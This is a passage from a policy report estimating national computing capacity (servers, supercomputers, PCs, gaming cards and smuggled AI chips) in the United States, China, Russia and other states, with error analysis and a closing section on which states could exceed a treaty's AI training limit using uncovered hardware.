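The other method starts with sellers inside China, where reporters have found dozens of vendors. Epoch multiplies the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which could be anywhere from 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves. This gives an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

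The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because some cases appear in both, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and both depend on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find. Averaging the two sets of simulations also narrows the final range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to capacity in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate covers one route into China. It supports a total in the hundreds of thousands but does little to settle whether the total is closer to 300,000 or to a million.

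Most smuggled computing capacity is in chips that a treaty would count. Epoch estimates that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were of the H100's generation, and that those smuggled in 2025 were split about evenly between that generation and its successor. The remaining 17% in 2024, mainly A100s, comes to about 29,000 chips, or 9,000 H100-equivalents, so smuggling adds almost nothing to China's legacy GPUs. A state would have to declare a smuggled H100 as an accelerator, and keeping it off the register would breach the treaty rather than exploit a gap in it.

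The estimate is still useful for comparison because its low and high ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about nine times the combined peak speed of all China's general-purpose servers in 2023. The uncertainty about covered chips in China is therefore larger than the total capacity of some classes of uncovered chips.

### Former mining cards

People used millions of graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum until September 2022, when a change in its design abruptly ended the work. Shortly before the change, the network was doing about 900 trillion calculations, or hashes, per second. That would have taken about 15 million cards if the typical card was an RTX 3070, which managed about 60 million hashes per second, or about 30 million if it was an older AMD RX 580, which managed about half that.

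The two assumptions give similar capacities because the older card is slower at ordinary arithmetic too. Fifteen million RTX 3070s have about 300 EFLOPS in FP32, and 30 million RX 580s have just under 200. Both figures are too high if purpose-built machines did some of the mining.

The location of these cards is mostly unknown. The University of Cambridge publishes a map of mining by country, but it covers Bitcoin, which miners produce with specialized chips. These chips can't really be repurposed, as Naik notes, so a country's share of Bitcoin mining doesn't measure its capacity for AI. China banned mining in 2021, and many operators moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia. Some took their cards with them, and others sold theirs in China.

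Many of the cards have since gone to gamers, so adding mining cards to gaming cards in a national total would count those twice. Some went into data centres. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum mining company. Many heavily used cards may also have failed in the four years since mining ended. Mining cards are best treated as part of the gaming total, with the 200 to 300 EFLOPS used only as an upper limit for the world.

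### Ranges by country

The table is in thousands of H100-equivalents, with one EFLOPS in FP32 counted as 1,000 H100-equivalents, as for servers. "No estimate" means the evidence above is insufficient for even a rough national figure. The ranges for PCs and gaming cards are based on rounded sales figures and assumed average speeds, and the gaming-card ranges also depend heavily on the assumed national shares. By these estimates, American PCs and gaming cards have roughly four to twelve times the peak speed of American general-purpose servers. In Hilbert and López's data for 2007, PCs worldwide had 22 times the capacity of servers, even without counting the PCs' graphics cards.

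| Thousands of H100-equivalents | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, excluding separate graphics cards | 350–840 | 225–600 | 225–540 |
| Gaming cards, including former mining cards | 400–1,200 | 300–1,200 | 300–800 |
| Games consoles (world about 1,100) | no estimate | no estimate, probably small | no estimate |
| A100 generation | 170–350 | 50–115 | 15–45 |
| V100s (world below about 125) | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
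| Chinese AI chips sold before 2024 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| For comparison: smuggled chips, mostly of kinds a treaty would count | not applicable | 290–1,600 | not applicable |

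## Russia and other states with few public figures

Russia probably has about 1% of the world's general-purpose server capacity, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 1.4%. For most smaller states, the evidence is indirect, such as server sales, rack counts and the size of the economy, and supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Why the figures thin out

Market researchers sell their data mainly to hardware companies, which want detail about their biggest markets, so smaller countries are often counted only within regions such as "Middle East and Africa". The World Bank adds that companies keep details of their infrastructure private, that countries have no common reporting standard, and that governments may treat the information as a matter of national security.

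Sanctions have made Russia's computing capacity harder to measure. Intel, AMD, Dell and other suppliers stopped selling there in March 2022. Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures a month later, and Western market research firms largely left. Servers kept arriving through third countries, so a machine that ends up in Russia may appear in trade statistics as a sale to another country.

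Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers, worth $300 million, to Russia in five months. The model holds eight AI accelerators, and the average price of about $270,000 suggests that the servers arrived with them installed, which would mean nearly 8,900 chips. A treaty would count these chips, but the shipment shows how much hardware the statistics can miss, so a total for Russia could be far off.

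Military machines are usually missing too. Russian media have reported that the Defence Ministry's command centre in Moscow has a computer capable of 16 petaflop/s (PFLOPS; 1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS). It is not on the TOP500, and no public test result supports the claim.

### Russia's servers

Russia came tenth in CAICT's 2020 ranking of countries by total compute, just behind India. The ranking gives no amounts, but Russia's share cannot have been more than 3.7% of the world's compute. Germany, the United Kingdom and France all ranked above Russia, and Europe as a whole had 11%, so a larger Russian share would have put those three countries together above Europe's total.

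The true share was probably much lower. CAICT found that a country's computing power closely follows the size of its economy. Countries other than the United States, China and Japan had 27% of the world's compute in 2020 and produced about 52% of its economic output. Russia produced a little under 2% of world output, so at the same ratio it would have had 0.9% of compute. That estimate includes AI hardware and supercomputers, and it predates the sanctions.

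Sales figures are closer to the data CAICT's server method requires. Before 2022, Russian customers bought roughly 150,000 servers a year. At that rate, six years of sales come to about 900,000 servers, a little over 1% of the roughly 78 million implied by CAICT's world total. The annual figure could be wrong by about 20% either way, so the share before sanctions was between 0.9% and 1.4%.

Sales since 2022 are much less certain. Counts of imported servers leave out the machines that Russian manufacturers such as Yadro assemble from imported processors. If sales halved in 2022 and stayed at that level while world sales held steady, Russia's share would have fallen by only about a fifth by the end of 2023, because the stock contains six years of purchases. By the end of 2026 it would be down by more than two-fifths, to about 0.65%. Russian owners have probably reduced the fall by keeping old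 servers longer.

Counting data-centre racks gives a lower figure. Russia's commercial data centres had about 70,000 racks at the end of 2023. At 5 kilowatts each, a typical rating, they could supply 350 megawatts, or 1.7% of the capacity of China's 8.1 million standard racks. Since China had about 28% of the world's server capacity, this implies a world share of 0.5% for Russia. But the count excludes most of the data centres that Yandex, the state-controlled bank Sber and government ministries run for themselves. If those sites have as much total capacity as the commercial ones, Russia's share is about 1%.

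Electricity use is a poor check on estimates of Russia's server capacity because cryptocurrency mining uses so much of it. President Putin said in 2024 that miners used about 16 terawatt-hours a year, whereas 700 megawatts of server racks running at full power all year would use about 6 terawatt-hours. Any electricity figure for "data centres" that includes mining halls would therefore overstate Russia's server capacity several times over.

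| Evidence | Date | Russia's implied share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's ranking, all compute | 2020 | below 3.7%, about 0.9% if it follows output |
| Server sales before sanctions | to 2021 | 0.9–1.4% |
| Server sales, if they halved in 2022 | end of 2026 | about 0.65% |
| Data-centre racks | end of 2023 | 0.5–1% |
| TOP500 performance | November 2026 | 0.35% |

The range of 0.6% to 1.4% comes from the sales figures. The upper end assumes that sanctions barely reduced purchases, and the lower end assumes that sanctions halved them. Of the world's 497 EFLOPS in 2023, that is 3 to 7 EFLOPS, or 3,000 to 7,000 H100-equivalents.

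### Russia's supercomputers

Russia has five machines on the November 2026 TOP500, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Yandex owns Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, and Sber owns Christofari Neo and Christofari. Their speeds, listed in the SecurityLab blog post *Суперкомпьютеры России* (2026), add up to 69 PFLOPS, or 0.35% of the list's total speed.

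Russia's position was much stronger five years earlier. In November 2021 it ranked eighth in the world by total supercomputer performance, with seven systems, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Chervonenkis, then the 19th fastest machine in the world, now ranks 107th at the same speed. Russia's share of total performance was about 2.4% in 2021 and has fallen mainly because the rest of the list grew more than sixfold.

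All five machines get most of their speed from GPUs, so Russia has no CPU-only system on the list. Yandex's three machines contain 3,776 A100s, according to OpenNET. Christofari Neo has roughly 800 more, and the older Christofari uses about 1,200 V100s. The GPUs in all five machines total about 1,600 H100-equivalents, all of which would be legacy capacity under a treaty that began with the H100.

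Russia also has its own ranking, the Top50, which covers former Soviet states and dates from 2004. *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings* (Kuleshov and Nikitenko, 2026) calls the Top50 the most complete source on Russian systems. Both researchers work at Moscow State University, which compiles the ranking. But SecurityLab reports that the Top50's public archive stops in March 2023.

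Older editions of the Top50 list show how little the smaller machines add. All 50 systems on the 34th edition, from early 2021, had a combined 20.2 PFLOPS, of which Christofari supplied 6.7, according to prog.world's *Top50 update*. By the September 2022 edition, the top five had 69 PFLOPS, according to ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Supercomputers Top Ranking of CIS Computer Systems* (2022). The four new machines among them had added three times as much as the whole earlier list. The smaller systems that never reach the TOP500 would raise Russia's total by perhaps a fifth.

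Newer machines missing from both lists leave a bigger gap. SecurityLab describes several, but their owners quote speeds that are hard to compare. A cluster at an unnamed Russian bank has 22 nodes of H100s and a quoted speed of "more than 700" PFLOPS on AI work. At the usual eight chips per node, it has 176 H100s, with a combined peak FP16 speed of only 174 PFLOPS. The higher figure evidently rests on a shorter number format and other favourable assumptions.

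Moscow State University's MSU-270 has "up to 400 AI petaflops", but the university has not published the number format. The machine equals about 100 H100s if that figure is inflated in the same way, or about 400 if it is plain FP16 speed. The online retailer Ozon has two clusters with 20 petaflops each, or perhaps 20 in total, which could equal 20 to 650 H100s depending on the format. Adding the bank's cluster and two smaller research machines gives 400 to 1,400 H100-equivalents outside the TOP500. Some of this capacity is actual H100s, which a treaty would count.

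Some of the listed capacity may no longer work. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centres and shut two of them completely, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. The first, in Sasovo, housed two Yandex supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). SecurityLab identifies them as Chervonenkis and Lyapunov and places a third, Galushkin, at the other closed site, in Vladimir. The data centre in Kaluga lost several modules. According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026), Yandex had called it its most powerful data centre in Russia.

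As of mid-October, Yandex had not disclosed whether the supercomputers were damaged. They account for 73% of Russia's listed performance. The November TOP500 still includes them because an entry records a past test result and does not show that the machine is running.

### Russia's personal devices

Russians bought 5 to 6 million PCs a year before 2022, a little under 2% of world sales, and have bought fewer since. These sales suggest that 25 to 40 million PCs are in use in Russia. The country's share of the world's gaming cards is harder to estimate. Its share of PC sales suggests about 2%. A little under a tenth of Steam users set the store's language to Russian, but many of them live in Kazakhstan, Belarus or elsewhere, so that figure is an upper limit.

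| Russia, thousands of H100-equivalents | Estimate |
|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | 3–7 |
| Supercomputers on the TOP500 (all legacy GPUs) | about 1.6 |
| Known machines outside the TOP500 | 0.4–1.4 |
| PCs, excluding separate graphics cards | 25–80 |
| Gaming cards | 40–350 |
| Games consoles, other older GPUs | no estimate |

### Nine other states

For other countries, economic output gives a starting point. If the European Union has 14% of the world's servers, it has about 0.8% of them for each 1% of world output it produces. The servers left for all countries outside the Union, the United States, China and Japan come to about 0.5% for each 1% of output. The server column below uses both ratios except where a note explains otherwise, and its figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

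The supercomputer shares for Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea come from OpenNET. Its figure of 8.0% for Japan is better than the estimate of 7% given earlier, which assumed an average speed for the smaller machines. The minimums for India and the Gulf states use the speeds of machines that *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* identified on the November 2025 list. An AI model researched and wrote that post, and its human editor did not recheck every number. The post's total for Russia includes only Chervonenkis and is less than a third of the real figure, so the post's other totals may also be far too low.

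| | TOP500 systems, November 2026 | Share of TOP500 performance | CAICT rank, 2020 | Rough share of world servers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46 | 8.0% | 3 | about 5% (from CAICT's shares) |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 2.4% | 6 | 1.6–2.6% |
| South Korea | 22 | 5.0% | 8 | 0.9–1.4% |
| India | 7 | at least 0.4% | 9 | 0.9–1.4% (set equal to South Korea's) |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | at least 0.7% | unranked | 0.5–0.8% |
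| United Arab Emirates | 6 | at least 0.6% | unranked | 0.2–0.4% |
| Malaysia | 2 or fewer | – | unranked | 0.2–0.3%, probably more by now |
| Iran | 2 or fewer, probably none | – | unranked | up to 0.2% |
| North Korea | 2 or fewer, probably none | – | unranked | up to 0.02% |

Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and India publish a lot about their supercomputers but much less about their servers. India's economy is about twice the size of South Korea's, but CAICT ranked India one place lower, so the table gives both countries the same range. A single machine can change a country's supercomputer share considerably. South Korea's rose from 3.2% to 5.0% in six months, almost entirely because of HANGANG.

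Output is a poor guide to computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia because much of their new capacity serves foreign customers. The Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and several hundred by 2025. Much of the growth in Malaysia and the Gulf is in AI accelerators, so it adds less to the non-accelerator capacity that a treaty might leave out. The two biggest Emirati machines on the list, for example, belong to the AI company Core42.

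The best available figure for Iran's supercomputers is for Simorgh, which the government unveiled in 2021 with a speed of 0.56 PFLOPS, too slow for the TOP500 even then. The World Bank names Iran and Malaysia among the countries with a "decent number" of internet servers and commercial data centres, but gives no counts. If Iran had 0.2% of the world total, it would have about 1,000 H100-equivalents in ordinary servers.

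The North Korean figure, fewer than 100 H100-equivalents, is only a calculation from South Korea's estimate of the North's economy. United Nations sanctions have banned exports of computers and other electronics to North Korea since 2017, which should keep the number low, but none of these data would include smuggled machines.

### How concentrated supercomputing is

By the World Bank's count, high-income countries had 86% of the systems on the TOP500 list and 97% of the list's computing capacity in June 2025, while low-income countries had none. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 3% of the systems and 1% of the capacity, although they produce 15% of the world's output and have 48% of its people.

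These figures are less informative about closed states than they seem. The World Bank has classed Russia as a high-income country since 2024, so the 97% high-income share includes Russia's machines. That share also depends on what China chooses to disclose. The Bank calls China's 2% of capacity a likely underestimate. Adding the two unlisted Chinese exascale machines at their reported speeds would have cut the high-income share to about 83%.

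Part of that correction has since happened. Adding LineShine, a single machine, to the list lowered high-income countries' share of the performance by at least nine percentage points. China had 12% in November 2026, so high-income countries had at most 88%.

Ordinary data centres are spread more widely. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity of co-location data centres (buildings where companies rent space for their own servers), upper-middle-income countries had 18% and lower-middle-income countries had 5%. These figures, from the research firm TeleGeography, measure capacity in megawatts, so they do not depend on voluntary submissions. They omit the data centres that cloud companies build for themselves, many of which are in rich countries.

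### Whether thin data hide large holdings

LineShine was already the world's fastest computer when it first appeared on the TOP500, which is the best evidence that a state can have far more computing capacity than the public record shows. If the Dell servers that reached Russia through India did carry H100s, that trade alone brought in more than five times the capacity of all Russia's listed supercomputers, and none of it appears in the country's TOP500 entries.

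Unlike China, Russia cannot make its own processors in quantity. It designs CPUs, including the Elbrus and Baikal lines, but Taiwan's TSMC made the advanced ones until 2022, and Russian factories are many generations behind. A Russian machine on LineShine's scale would therefore need tens of thousands of imported chips, and purchases that large tend to leave traces in other countries' trade records. Reporters found the Indian shipments in such records.

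The known Russian machines also suggest modest holdings. Russian companies and universities advertise clusters of a few hundred chips, and the country's fastest listed supercomputer dates from 2021. Kazakhstan, with an economy about an eighth the size of Russia's, has two clusters on the November list with a combined 38 PFLOPS, more than half of Russia's total. Sanctions explain part of this contrast because they give Russian owners a reason to keep new hardware off the list.

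The strikes on Yandex closed two sites and damaged a third, disrupting cloud services, payments and deliveries across Russia, according to Antoniuk. A country with a large reserve of idle servers might have recovered more smoothly, although a private company's outage shows little about how much computing capacity the armed forces have.

The scarcity of public data most likely means that these countries have relatively few ordinary servers. Hundreds of thousands of extra machines would be hard to buy, power and staff without showing up in sales or rack counts, and Russia would need about 900,000 more to double its share from 1% to 2%. The same data are much weaker evidence about accelerators, because a few thousand modern chips fit in one building and could match the combined computing capacity of all the general-purpose servers in Russia.

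## How precise national estimates can be

An estimate can be good enough for one purpose but useless for another. Russia's server total could be wrong by a factor of two, for example, and China would still have far more servers. Precision can refer to a country's total capacity in EFLOPS, its percentage share of world capacity, or its rank among countries.

### Totals, shares and ranks

Analysts estimate total capacity by multiplying the number of machines by their average speed, so an error in the speed changes the total by the same percentage. An error common to all countries doesn't affect a country's share of the world total, because it changes both totals by the same factor.

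If servers everywhere averaged 4.8 TFLOP/s in 2023, rather than the 6.4 that CAICT's figures for China imply, China's estimated capacity would fall from 140 EFLOPS to 105, the United States' from 179 to 134 and the world's from 497 to 373. China would still have 28% of the total and the United States 36%. If only Chinese servers averaged 4.8 TFLOP/s, China's share would drop to 23%.

How confidently two countries can be ranked depends on the gap between their estimates. The United States had 1.28 times China's server capacity in 2023, so a modest error could reverse their order. China had at least 20 times Russia's capacity, which is too large a gap for any plausible error to close. The order of India and South Korea is unknown because the evidence gives both the same range.

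Estimates of countries' shares also stay accurate for longer than estimates of their totals. CAICT's newest server figures are nearly three years old, and IDC and Inspur's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), a yearly report on computing in China, forecast growth of 72% in general-purpose compute between 2023 and 2026. At that rate, China's 140 EFLOPS would now be about 240, but its share would be unchanged if other countries grew as fast. Growth forecasts also change. IDC's *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) forecasts growth of 27.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, up from 18.8% in the previous edition. Over five years, the higher rate would multiply capacity by 3.4 instead of 2.4.

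### China's conflicting totals

Unlike the US government, Chinese officials publish a national figure for computing capacity every few months, but these figures seem to contradict one another by as much as a factor of eight.

| Date | Published by | What it counts | Number format | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | CAICT | All devices sold in six years | FP32 | 435 |
| End of 2023 | Industry ministry | Data centres | FP32 | 230 |
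| End of 2024 | Industry ministry | Data centres | FP32 | 280, including 90 for AI |
| End of 2024 | IDC and Inspur | AI only | FP16 | 725 |
| March 2025 | Industry ministry | AI only | probably FP16 | 748 |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | AI only | probably FP16 | 788 |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | AI only | FP16 | 1,590 |
| September 2026 | A research centre under the ministry | AI only | probably FP16 | 2,592 |

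Breaking down the two 2023 totals shows that scope, the usual explanation, is probably not the main reason they differ. CAICT counts every device sold, while the ministry counts only those in data centres. CAICT's 435 EFLOPS consists of 140 in ordinary servers, 289 in AI servers and 5 in supercomputers. A national survey of data resources, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, puts AI at 30% of the ministry's 2023 total, or 69 EFLOPS, which leaves 161 for everything else.

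The two sources nearly agree on non-AI capacity, which CAICT puts at 145 EFLOPS and the ministry at 161. If machines in offices and factories explained the gap between their AI totals, a similar gap should appear for ordinary servers. More likely, CAICT and the ministry converted the speed of AI chips from FP16 to FP32 in different ways. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s in FP16. Halving that gives 156, but the chip's ordinary FP32 circuits reach only 19.5, so the choice of method can change an AI total eightfold.

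Number format also explains the roughly eightfold gap between 90 and 725 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the official total as FP32, while IDC and Inspur use FP16. An A100 is 16 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, a V100 is 8 times as fast, and an H20 is a little over 3 times as fast. A mixed stock of chips could easily average 8, so the gap does not mean that the lower figure leaves out hardware.

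Officials then switched from FP32 to FP16 themselves. Their AI figure went from 90 EFLOPS in December 2024 to 748 in March 2025, and the administration's report for 2025 labels its figure of 1,590 as FP16. For a while, though, the percentages were still based on FP32. China's 2023 computing plan, as translated by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, set a target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% for AI. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the national total. That would make the total 2,137 EFLOPS and leave 1,389 for ordinary servers and supercomputers, seven times what they had three months earlier. The article evidently pairs an FP16 amount with an FP32 percentage.

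Later increases are mostly real growth. The official AI figure rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) to 1,590 by the end of the year. IDC's figures support growth on roughly that scale. IDC expects 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, an increase of 87.9% (赵, 2026, *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*), which implies 1,371 for 2025. Its earlier forecast for 2025 was 1,037.

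The remaining gap between IDC's 1,371 EFLOPS and the National Data Administration's 1,590 may be a difference between agencies. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026, up 146% in a year, so the figure for September 2025 was about 1,054. By March 2026 it was 1,882. Interpolating between those two dates suggests 1,400 to 1,470 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which is closer to IDC's figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million H100-equivalents in China at that date, including smuggled chips. That is close to the 1.6 million equivalent to 1,590 EFLOPS, given how different the origins of the two numbers are.

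These figures all measure installed capacity. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official "utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities in June 2026. This rate presumably measures how much of the capacity has users, not how fully a training run uses the hardware.

Estimates for ordinary servers differ only slightly. For 2023, IDC and Inspur report 59.3 EFLOPS in FP64, and doubling that to convert it to FP32 gives 119. CAICT reports 140, and the ministry's figure is about 156 without supercomputers, so the highest estimate is 1.3 times the lowest. The spread was similar a year later, with 143 from IDC and Inspur, 170 from Frost & Sullivan and roughly 185 from the ministry.

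These estimates are not fully independent, since CAICT and IDC both start from IDC's records of server shipments. Official figures can also look better supported than they are. The 280 EFLOPS figure appears in the administration's report, the data survey and China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), but these are not three separate estimates, and the survey took the figure from the website of a government conference.

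### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 The Star reprinted a South China Morning Post article, *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, that presented one of these official figures as hidden capacity. It compared China's 1,882 EFLOPS of AI compute with the country's total on the TOP500. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS, which matches China's TOP500 total at the time.

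The comparison mixes short number formats with FP64, as noted in the article. The article's conversion reduces 1,882 EFLOPS to between 120 and 230, which lowers the multiple to between 400 and 700.

The rest of the gap arises because the 1,882 EFLOPS covers AI chips in data centres across China, and owners in any country rarely submit such machines to the TOP500. The United States has 7.8 EFLOPS on the TOP500 and, if it holds 72% of the world total, around 12,000 EFLOPS of AI compute in FP16. The article's method would therefore put American computing capacity at 1,600 times "current estimates".

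The multiple is also unstable. It falls from 6,000 to about 1,100 with the September 2026 figure for AI and the November 2026 list, even though China's AI capacity had grown by more than a third. It falls mainly because LineShine had joined the list.

The capacity was also public. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that a vice-minister announced it at a press conference. Two exascale supercomputers that China never submitted to the list are better evidence of undisclosed capacity. At their reported speeds, they would have raised China's listed total in April about eightfold, which is a serious gap in the record but far smaller than 6,000-fold.

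Some unit errors are simpler. Gu writes that the AI clusters of the chip company Tecorigin support workloads of more than 1.2 petaflop/s for over 200 universities and companies. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports more than 1,200 petaflop/s for the same company. The larger number must be right, because a single H100 performs nearly one petaflop/s.

### An error calculation

Even with the right units, an estimate of a country's servers depends on four uncertain inputs: how many servers companies shipped, how long owners keep them, how fast each one is and how many went to that country. These inputs are multiplied together, so it is convenient to express each error as a factor. A factor of 1.5 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

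Independent errors partly offset one another, so multiplying the factors together would exaggerate the result. The standard method takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

combined factor = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²]

The first column below uses illustrative inputs of a size one might assume for a country with little data. The second uses values from the published evidence on China.

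| Source of error | Illustrative factor | China's servers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers shipped | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| Lifetime | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Speed per machine | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Allocation to the country | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Combined, if errors are independent | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Combined, if all errors point the same way | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The Chinese column takes shipments from the official server count, which is 9% above CAICT's. Counting eight years of sales instead of six would add 19%, so the lifetime factor is 1.2. CAICT's total is 18% above IDC's, which suggests a speed factor of 1.2, though some of that difference may come from lifetime. The allocation factor is slightly wider than the 27% to 31% range that the electricity check gave for China's share. All four values involve judgement but have some supporting evidence.

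China's 140 EFLOPS then becomes a range of about 105 to 190, which includes all three published estimates. If each input range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, so does the resulting range. A 95% range requires squaring the combined factor, which gives 1.8 for China and 3.1 for the illustrative case.

Errors in lifetime and speed cancel in a country's share to the extent that they are common to all countries. That leaves an error factor of 1.35 with the illustrative inputs and 1.14 with the Chinese inputs, which put China's share at roughly 25% to 32%.

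The same method can estimate how likely one country is to rank above another. With an allocation factor of 1.15 for the United States, there is about an 87% chance that it had more server capacity than China in 2023. With the illustrative inputs, the chance is 72%.

The European Union's total is less certain than China's because its share could be anywhere from 12% to 20%. That range gives an allocation factor of 1.3 and a combined factor of about 1.5. The ranges given earlier for gaming cards come from multiplying the lowest world total by the lowest share and the highest total by the highest share. Treating the errors in the world total and the share as independent would narrow China's range from 300–1,200 EFLOPS to about 370–980 EFLOPS.

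Treating the errors as independent is only an approximation. A country whose owners keep servers longer has more machines but a lower average speed, so errors in the machine count and the average speed partly cancel. But an error in IDC's shipment records would affect both CAICT's total and IDC's, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

The formula also covers only estimation errors. It does not account for a mislabelled number format, which can change an estimate by a factor of eight, or for a supercomputer unknown to outsiders.

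### What better evidence could add

An honest declaration of every server's model and purchase date would give an almost exact national total. China's experience suggests that a complete count is hard even for a country's own government. At the end of 2025, its national platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS and assign work to 96 EFLOPS, according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. Those figures are 54% and 6% of the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute officially in place, assuming all three use the same number format. Global Times later reported that the platform covered 1,129 facilities. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry had announced coordinated nationwide monitoring by September 2026.

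Partial coverage would still help. If declarations covered 54% of China's ordinary servers and the rest stayed as uncertain as they are now, the combined factor would fall from 1.3 to about 1.15.

Inspections could achieve much the same by sampling. If average capacity per server varies between data centres by a factor of 1.5, inspectors could estimate the national average to within about 6% by recording the age and model of the servers at 50 randomly chosen sites. That would nearly eliminate the errors in lifetime and speed, and again leave a combined factor of about 1.15. But a sample of declared sites can't be used to estimate capacity at undeclared ones, so inspections improve a national total only as far as the list of sites is complete.

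Customs records would help less with China. They bear on shipments and allocation, and removing the errors in both would only reduce the factor from 1.34 to 1.29. Chinese brands also sell about 81% of the country's general-purpose servers, by CAICT's count, so most finished machines never cross a border, though their processors often do. Intel and AMD supplied 86% of the world's data-centre CPUs in 2023, according to Mercury Research figures that CAICT quotes. Sales records from those two companies would be more useful than most customs data if they showed where the chips ended up and not just who paid.

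For the European Union, good shipment and allocation data would reduce the uncertainty factor from about 1.5 to 1.3. The estimate for Russia could improve more, but researchers would need customs records from the countries its servers pass through.

Metered electricity data would be independent of sales data, but national estimates of data-centre electricity use are too rough to improve the estimate of China's total capacity. The IEA's and CAICT's estimates differ by a factor of 1.44, which is wider than the uncertainty about the servers. Single machines are also hard to detect in a national figure. LineShine's processors draw about 31 megawatts at full load, or 0.3% of the average demand of China's data centres. Metering by site, which Ireland's statistics office uses for its data-centre figures, is much more informative.

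None of this would help much with personal devices, which are too numerous to inspect and too small to meter separately. Private companies probably hold the best evidence. Microsoft presumably knows roughly how many active Windows PCs each country has, and Valve knows which graphics cards Steam users own and where they connect from. If both published national figures, the number of PCs would be fairly certain, and estimates of how gaming cards are divided among countries would no longer rely on language settings.

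### Grades of confidence

The grades below apply to national totals in EFLOPS or H100-equivalents, as of the dates of the earlier estimates. Each grade reflects the width of the range and the quality of the evidence behind it.

- A: the true total is probably within a factor of 1.4 of the middle of the range.
- B: it is probably within a factor of 2.
- C: only the order of magnitude is reliable, with an error of up to about a factor of 4.
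- D: there is no estimate worth using.

| | United States | China | European Union | Japan | Russia | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Supercomputers, all types | A | C | A | A | C | B to D |
| Supercomputers with CPUs only | C | C | C | A | C | C |
| PCs, excluding separate graphics cards | B | B | B | D | B | D |
| Gaming cards | C | C | C | D | C | D |
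| Games consoles | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| A100-generation GPUs | B | B | C | D | C | D |
| V100s and other older AI chips | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The figure for China's servers gets an A because three estimates agree within a factor of 1.3 and the electricity data are compatible with them. The figure for its supercomputers gets a C because an unknown number of them are missing from the TOP500.

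The American and European grades for CPU-only supercomputers are low because nobody has added up the many small machines on the TOP500 list by country and processor type. The full TOP500 data would allow this, so a few hours' work could raise both grades to A. Japan already has an A because Fugaku makes up most of its total.

Some countries' shares of computing capacity can be estimated more precisely than their totals. The United States has 350 to 420 million of the world's roughly 1.55 billion PCs, or 23% to 27%. If average PC speed is similar everywhere, it hardly affects the US share of PC computing capacity. For gaming cards, shares are no more precise than totals, because most of the uncertainty is in the shares themselves.

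## Which states hold enough to matter for evading a treaty

China and the United States could each exceed a strict limit on AI training within about three months by using 1% of their ordinary servers, if the machines worked together even moderately well. Either country would have to take over a large part of its national stock to approach the largest training runs of 2026 with ordinary servers. China's LineShine supercomputer comes closest to that scale, and most smaller states fall far short of it.

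### Two tests

A state can hold enough computing capacity to matter by either of two tests. It passes the limit test if, using only capacity that the treaty leaves uncovered, it could exceed the treaty's training limit within a year. The limit used here is the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft. A state passes the harder frontier test if it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, which would approach the largest runs by AI companies.

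The one-year window is a judgement. A longer run gives inspectors more time to detect it, ties up the machines for longer and may produce a model that is already out of date.

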